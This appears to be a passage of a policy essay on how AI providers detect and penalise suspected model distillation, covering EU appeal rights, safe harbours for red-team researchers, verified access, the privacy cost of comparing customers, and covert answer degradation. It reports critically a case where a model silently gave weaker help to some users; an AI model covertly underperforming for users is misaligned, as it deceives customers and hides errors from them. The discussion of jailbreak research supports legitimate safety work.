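In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend or close an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. Online platforms, apart from small firms, must also offer a free complaints process that doesn't rely on automated decisions alone. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Most of these decisions probably concerned social media posts, so the figure is weak evidence about bans for distillation, but it does show that appeals can uncover mistakes on a very large scale.

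The law covers only part of what AI providers do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of its chat service, Claude.ai, fall within the law's scope. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT, a video tool and a developer forum, but not the API. The developers most likely to resemble distillers may therefore have the least protection under this law.

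EU data-protection law may help some wrongly flagged users. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision under a contract, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A freelancer who loses most of their income has a stronger case than someone who used the model for recipes. The right belongs to individuals, so a company can't invoke it over its own account.

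Elsewhere, a customer's rights may depend mostly on the contract. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, finds nothing in Anthropic's API usage policy that requires the company to give notice or allow an appeal before ending access. That is an outsider's interpretation, but it illustrates how an appeal form that a company chooses to offer differs from a right that a customer can enforce.

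### Protecting researchers without protecting attackers

Independent researchers often look for weaknesses in AI systems. If they can lose their accounts for doing so, some will avoid the most useful tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow agreed rules for testing and disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal to those who lose their accounts.

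Any attacker can claim to be a researcher, so a provider can't exempt everyone who says so. Approving researchers in advance makes the claim harder to fake, but it favours people with a well-known employer. Protecting them after the fact is open to anyone who can show careful work and responsible disclosure, but by then a suspension may have ruined an experiment. A provider could use both and limit the exemption to the planned test, so that a researcher with permission to study jailbreaks couldn't also collect millions of answers.

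*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up that Longpre led, calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to share reports among all the companies affected. This would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models and create a record that a wrongly suspended researcher could cite.

US law offers researchers little help so far. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It attributed many of the researchers' difficulties to the platforms' control over accounts rather than to that law. Even an exemption wouldn't oblige a company to restore a researcher's account.

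#### Verified access and its limits

Verification can protect evaluation teams from false alarms. A team could register its accounts and benchmark with the provider, which would then ignore the expected pattern and investigate only if the team departed from it. But a provider that knows which accounts belong to evaluators could give them better answers than ordinary customers, or prepare its model for the benchmark. To reduce this risk, an independent body could hold the register and confirm a team's identity only after the provider had flagged its accounts.

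Verification also excludes some honest people. A student may have no company documents, and a journalist may have good reason not to hand over a passport. The provider also has to protect the identity documents it collects, which would be valuable to thieves. Offering basic access without verification reduces both problems.

A provider can avoid accusing anyone by using measures that apply to every customer, such as showing only summaries of the model's reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic trained test models on Claude's outputs and measured them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so withholding the full reasoning lowered the distilled model's score by less than nine percentage points.

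### The privacy cost of comparing customers

To detect a distributed campaign, the provider has to compare conversations from unrelated users. These conversations may contain medical questions, unpublished research or a law firm's client files. Customers who accept abuse checks on each request may not expect the provider to keep their requests for weeks and compare them with strangers' requests.

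Replacing the text with embeddings, the lists of numbers that many detectors use, isn't enough to anonymize it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings.

Some detectors need less stored data than others. Khilar's monitor needs only the average and spread of the past four weeks' topics, plus one score for each of at least eight earlier weeks. A provider could therefore delete most individual data soon after each weekly test, though it would need to keep the text of flagged accounts for review. The cluster-based monitor described earlier is more intrusive because it has to keep the suspicious conversations.

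The GDPR allows companies to process some personal data for security, but they must collect only what they need and keep it only as long as necessary. But more data can also protect honest customers. For example, payment records might show that ten similar accounts belong to ten unrelated students, and a provider that refuses to look at those records may wrongly flag all ten. It makes sense to check the least sensitive data first and look at conversations or identity records only for accounts that remain suspicious.

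### Should a suspected customer know?

Providers can restrict customers openly or give them worse answers without telling them. Anthropic tried the covert approach in June 2026 and abandoned it within days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers found the policy in a 319-page safety document for the new model Claude Fable 5, which would silently give less capable help with some requests related to advanced AI development. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users when it switched them to the older Opus 4.8, and to give API customers a reason for each refusal.

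In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it. The company thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. This is a serious argument, because a safeguard that is hard to find doesn't need to block as many harmless borderline requests. Anthropic nevertheless called its decision "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restrictions entirely.

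Secrecy removes one of the best ways to discover false positives, because customers don't appeal against a restriction they can't see. Secretly weakened answers can also do more damage than refusals, because a developer who could have switched models after a refusal may instead rely on a subtly worse answer. An evaluation team could publish a weakened model's score as the normal model's. In the example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the provider would give worse answers to 999 legitimate customers. If each sent 1,000 requests before anyone noticed, almost a million answers would be affected.

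The US agencies' advice to alter responses subtly for suspected distillers is therefore hard to justify when precision is low. It is easier to justify when the provider has near-certain evidence, such as metadata that traces an account to a known campaign, but the provider can then usually ban the account or openly withhold the output instead. A general warning in the terms of service that answers may be altered would be more honest than saying nothing, but it wouldn't help customers tell which answers to trust.

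Temporary silence while the provider traces the rest of a network is easier to defend. The customer loses little if the service keeps working normally. The provider could set a limit of, say, 30 days, after which it would have to restrict the account openly or drop the case.
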